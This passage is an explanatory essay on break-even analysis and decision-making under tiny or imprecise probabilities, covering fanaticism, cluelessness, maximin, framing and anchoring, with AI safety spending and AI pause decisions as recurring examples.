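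Monton's rule also needs a cutoff, and wherever it is set, risks that people ignore individually can add up to a danger. Suppose everyone ignores chances below 1 in a million, and 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1-in-2-million chance of disaster. Each laboratory treats its own risk as zero, but together they create a risk of about 0.05%.

Another difficulty is that almost any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version of the rule that ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some small total probability. This version would rule out the positronium research but not AI safety work. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.999999% changes it by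 only 1 in 100 million, but the rule doesn't ignore extinction, because a 5% risk is not remote.

A different approach is to limit how good an outcome can be. Suppose the value of saving *N* lives is

*N* ÷ (*N* + 1 billion),

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. The $1 billion, worth 100 lives, then has a value of about 1 in 10 million. Since nothing is worth more than 1, a measure at this price can never break even with a fall in risk smaller than 1 in 10 million, however many future lives are at stake.

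Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit of this kind makes our decisions depend on remote events that we can't affect. If the formula counts the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, the smallest fall that could break even drops from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in a billion, because the value of 100 extra lives shrinks far more than the value of a vast future does. Whether to pay for an AI safety measure would then depend partly on how many people lived in the distant past.

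Buchak's theory of risk aversion gives less weight to unlikely gains. This makes the break-even test much stricter, but the break-even probability still approaches zero as the stakes grow, unless something else limits the value of the outcome. Suppose the $1 billion measure either saves everyone or achieves nothing. If the analyst squares the probability, as in the common version of the theory, the measure breaks even at about a 1-in-9,000 chance of saving everyone alive, compared with 1 in 80 million without risk aversion. For 10 quadrillion lives, it breaks even at 1 in 10 million.

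Doubts about ethics don't solve the problem either. Someone who is 99% sure that future lives shouldn't count, and who averages over moral theories as they would over facts, must still count an expected 100 trillion lives, which makes their break-even probability 1 in a trillion.

But fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit, even a certain one. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* adds that such people should in practice care only about infinite payoffs, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position, that rational people may differ, within limits, in how much weight they give to extreme risks. If that is right, two people could accept the same break-even value of 1 in 100 trillion, agree that a measure meets it, and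 still reasonably disagree about whether to adopt the measure.

### Tiny probabilities and AI risk

Many arguments about AI risk don't need to count quadrillions of future lives, because they put the risk at 1% or more. Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave only 0.38%, but even at that probability, the $1 billion measure breaks even if it removes about one part in 300,000 of the risk, counting only people now alive. People can still doubt that a particular measure would reduce the risk by that much.

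Even when a danger is large, the chance that one person's contribution averts it can be tiny. Suppose $1 billion of safety work would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A gift of $5,000 then lowers it by 1 in 2 billion, which saves about four lives in expectation. The same money spent on malaria nets would save about one. A donor who ignores chances below 1 in a million will choose the nets. But if that donor could vote on the whole programme, which would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, they might well support it. It seems strange to approve of the programme but regard each of the 200,000 gifts that could pay for it as worthless, so donors who want to use a cutoff should probably apply it to the programme.

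### When all anyone has is a range

A break-even value can also fail to settle a decision at ordinary probabilities. In the earlier example, where a pause means a loss of 5 units and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the break-even probability is 5%. Someone who thinks any figure from 0.1% to 20% is reasonable can't say whether to pause.

Averaging the range does not settle whether to pause, because the average depends on how the probability is spread across the range. If every value between 0.1% and 20% is equally likely, the average is about 10%, which favours the pause. But people often think about risk in multiples, so that 0.1% to 1% is as wide a step as 1% to 10%. If the probability is spread evenly on that scale, the average is about 3.8%, which favours going ahead. Someone who has no reason to prefer one scale should not trust either average.

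Philosophers use imprecise probabilities to describe someone who can't settle on a single probability. The person has a set of probabilities and treats each as an acceptable reading of the evidence. There are several competing rules for deciding what to do when the probabilities in the set would lead to different choices.

| Rule | What it allows | Verdict on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | any option, unless another is better at every probability in the range | either choice |
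| Liberal rule | any option that is best at some probability in the range | either choice |
| Restrictive rule | only an option that is best at every probability in the range | neither choice |
| Gamma-maxmin | the option with the least bad expected result at its worst probability | pause |

Under the restrictive rule, neither choice is permissible, although the person has to make one of them. Gamma-maxmin always gives an answer, but it treats the most pessimistic figure for each option as correct. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

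Maximality and the liberal rule can give different verdicts when there are more than two options. Suppose a half-measure costs 3 units and halves the risk. It is worse than going ahead at any risk below 6% and worse than pausing at any risk above 4%, so it is never the best choice. The liberal rule therefore forbids it, but maximality allows it because neither alternative is better at every probability.

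Maximality also lets people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's probability for an event ranges from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Together the bets guarantee $5, but the rule lets the person refuse both, one after the other. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback but still thinks no other rule is better overall, because maximality doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none.

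A measure that sacrifices less may avoid the problem. For example, one that works as well as the pause but sacrifices only 0.1 units breaks even at 0.1%, the bottom of this person's range.

### Not knowing what an action will do overall

A donor may even be unsure whether a project does more good than harm. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem and thinks only one is serious.

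If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, which affects who meets whom and which children are born. One of their descendants might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her might equally lead to a dictator, and neither story is more plausible than the other. Greaves thinks we should give such possibilities equal probabilities, so that they cancel out in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness.

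In complex cluelessness, the reasons on each side are of different kinds and don't cancel. Malaria nets save children, which may make the population larger, or smaller if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. There is evidence for each of these effects but no agreed way to weigh them.

Mogensen takes this argument further. He compares the nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. At the time, the nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. But he thinks most of the difference in their expected value comes from very long-run effects, including small changes in the chance of human extinction, and that nobody knows which charity those effects favour. If at least one reasonable set of probabilities favours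 the wishes, under maximality even someone who cares only about doing the most good may give to either charity. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove reasonable probabilities vary so widely, and that his argument rests largely on intuition.

Choosing a charity that works directly on preventing extinction doesn't remove the difficulty because, as he notes, we lack good evidence that such work achieves its aims. If an AI safety project's possible harm is as large as its possible good, it breaks even, as before, at a 50% chance of harm. A donor who can only narrow that chance to between 30% and 60% can't tell whether the project is good or bad in expectation, however large its effect might be.

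Greaves thinks a simpler view may turn out to be correct, on which people should settle on their best estimates, work out the expected values and accept the answer. Lewis (2023) develops a response along these lines in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, which attributes the trouble to the fragility of the estimates. A donor can put the chance of a donation backfiring at exactly 45% and also expect that a week's reading could move that estimate to 30% or 60%. The donor can reach a verdict today but has a strong reason to do the reading first.

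### Preparing for the worst case

Regulators face a similar problem with new technologies. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein considers cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

Break-even analysis needs informative upper or lower bounds on harms and benefits. If some use of AI does $500 million of harm and brings at least $600 million of benefits, banning it would be a mistake. But if both the harm and the benefits could be anything from nothing to $900 billion or more, break-even analysis can't help.

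When the stakes are very large and the probabilities vague, some people follow the maximin rule and choose the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot. In the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the second seems wiser.

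Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein doubts that real disputes often meet the condition about gains. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth.

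The pause example shows how little maximin takes into account. The worst loss is 5 from pausing and 100 from going ahead, so maximin favours the pause. It would still favour the pause if the worst loss from pausing were 99. If a pause might let a more reckless developer build the same system, both options have the same worst case, human extinction, and maximin favours neither.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he allows exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the later paper, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring a country $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose it $10 million. Under maximin, the country would ban the technology, but if it can easily afford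 to lose $10 million, it should probably take the chance. This rough comparison of costs and benefits needs no probabilities, but it works only when one side is clearly larger. In arguments about advanced AI, both the hoped-for gains and the feared losses are enormous.

### Values that have no exchange rate

Under some moral views, there is no break-even point. For example, someone may hold that no benefit, however large, makes it right to expose people to a risk of death without their consent. Häggström expected most people to treat questions about an acceptable risk of an AI apocalypse this way.

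A common reply is that people's choices reveal how much weight they give to different values, whatever they say. Someone who insists on consent probably drives a car, which puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. If a trip is worth $10 to the driver and has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone, the driver seems to value avoiding that wrong at no more than $1 billion. Greaves mentions a more general version of this point, which is that with enough freedom in defining value, a theorist can write a formula that ranks actions the same way as almost any moral theory, including theories that aren't framed in terms of maximising anything.

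The economist Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. A probability that fits someone's behaviour may have no evidence behind it, and they needn't rely on it for their next decision.

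The answer applies to weights as well. An observer can calculate $1 billion from the car trip, but the driver never used that figure. The driver may think their principle doesn't forbid ordinary driving, a risk that nearly everyone imposes and benefits from. Choices also imply different weights on different occasions. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the United States paid about $180 million for each life its air marshals saved. Its agencies usually value a life at about $10 million.

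People with absolute principles still have to decide what to do about small risks, because almost every action has some chance of harming someone. If they would forbid an AI launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone but permit one with a 1 in a billion chance, their principle stops applying somewhere in between, and they can say roughly where. Like the minimum scores for AI systems, this limit stays the same however large the gain. The analyst can remove the options that exceed it and use break-even analysis to compare the rest.

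### Choosing what to solve for

Even people who agree on the facts and the values can describe the same result in ways that sound very different. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and the accident it guards against would do $100 billion of damage. The rule breaks even when

chance of the accident × share of that chance the rule removes = 1%.

An analyst can hold any of the inputs fixed and solve for the remaining one.

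| Inputs held fixed | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| The rule costs $1 billion, the damage is $100 billion and the rule removes half the risk | "The risk need only be 2%" |
| The rule costs $1 billion, the damage is $100 billion and the risk is 2% | "The rule must remove half the risk" |
| The damage is $100 billion, the risk is 2% and the rule removes half of it | "The rule is worth up to $1 billion" |
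| The rule costs $1 billion, the risk is 2% and the rule removes half of it | "The accident must do at least $100 billion of damage" |

All four statements describe the same point. A supporter of the rule will probably choose the first, which makes the test sound easy, and an opponent will choose the second. A fair report would also state the fixed inputs and add that the rule also breaks even if the risk is 10% and the rule removes a tenth of it. The choice of units has a similar effect. A measure that must lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 80 million sounds almost certain to pass, but the equivalent requirement that it save 100 lives in expectation sounds more demanding.

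The choice of alternative matters too. Bostrom's break-even risk fell from 97% to 32% because the alternative to launching now changed from never launching to launching later. The choice of default, the option people follow until someone proves they shouldn't, also matters, and the break-even calculation doesn't determine who should have to prove their case. In the pause example, with the person whose range is 0.1% to 20%, the company goes ahead if the default is to go ahead unless the risk is shown to exceed 5%, but pauses if the default is to pause unless the risk is shown to be below 5%.

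One way to choose a default is to compare the largest mistake each option could lead to. If the risk is 0.1%, pausing wastes 4.9 units. If it is 20%, going ahead loses 15 units more than pausing, so pausing is the safer default. If the range is instead 0.1% to 8%, going ahead loses at most 3 units more than pausing, which makes going ahead the safer default.

### How people judge thresholds and small chances

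A published break-even value may also influence the estimates that people compare with it, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

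A break-even value may anchor people's probability estimates. Someone who has just considered whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 2% may give a lower estimate than someone who has considered whether it is above 30%. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 anchoring experiment, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates even though it appeared to be random. A figure from an expert report could well have more influence. An analyst can guard against this by collecting people's estimates before showing them the break-even value.

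People make further errors with very small probabilities, and Wilkinson collects several examples. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People can also overestimate a small chance when examples come easily to mind.

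Wilkinson concludes that we shouldn't put much trust in the intuition that fanatical verdicts are absurd. The same evidence is a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that a project lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 80 million rather than by a hundredth of that. Errors in judging small probabilities also matter at more ordinary levels of risk. Someone who treats a 1% chance as zero will reject a precaution that breaks even at 0.5%, even if they accept every number in the calculation.
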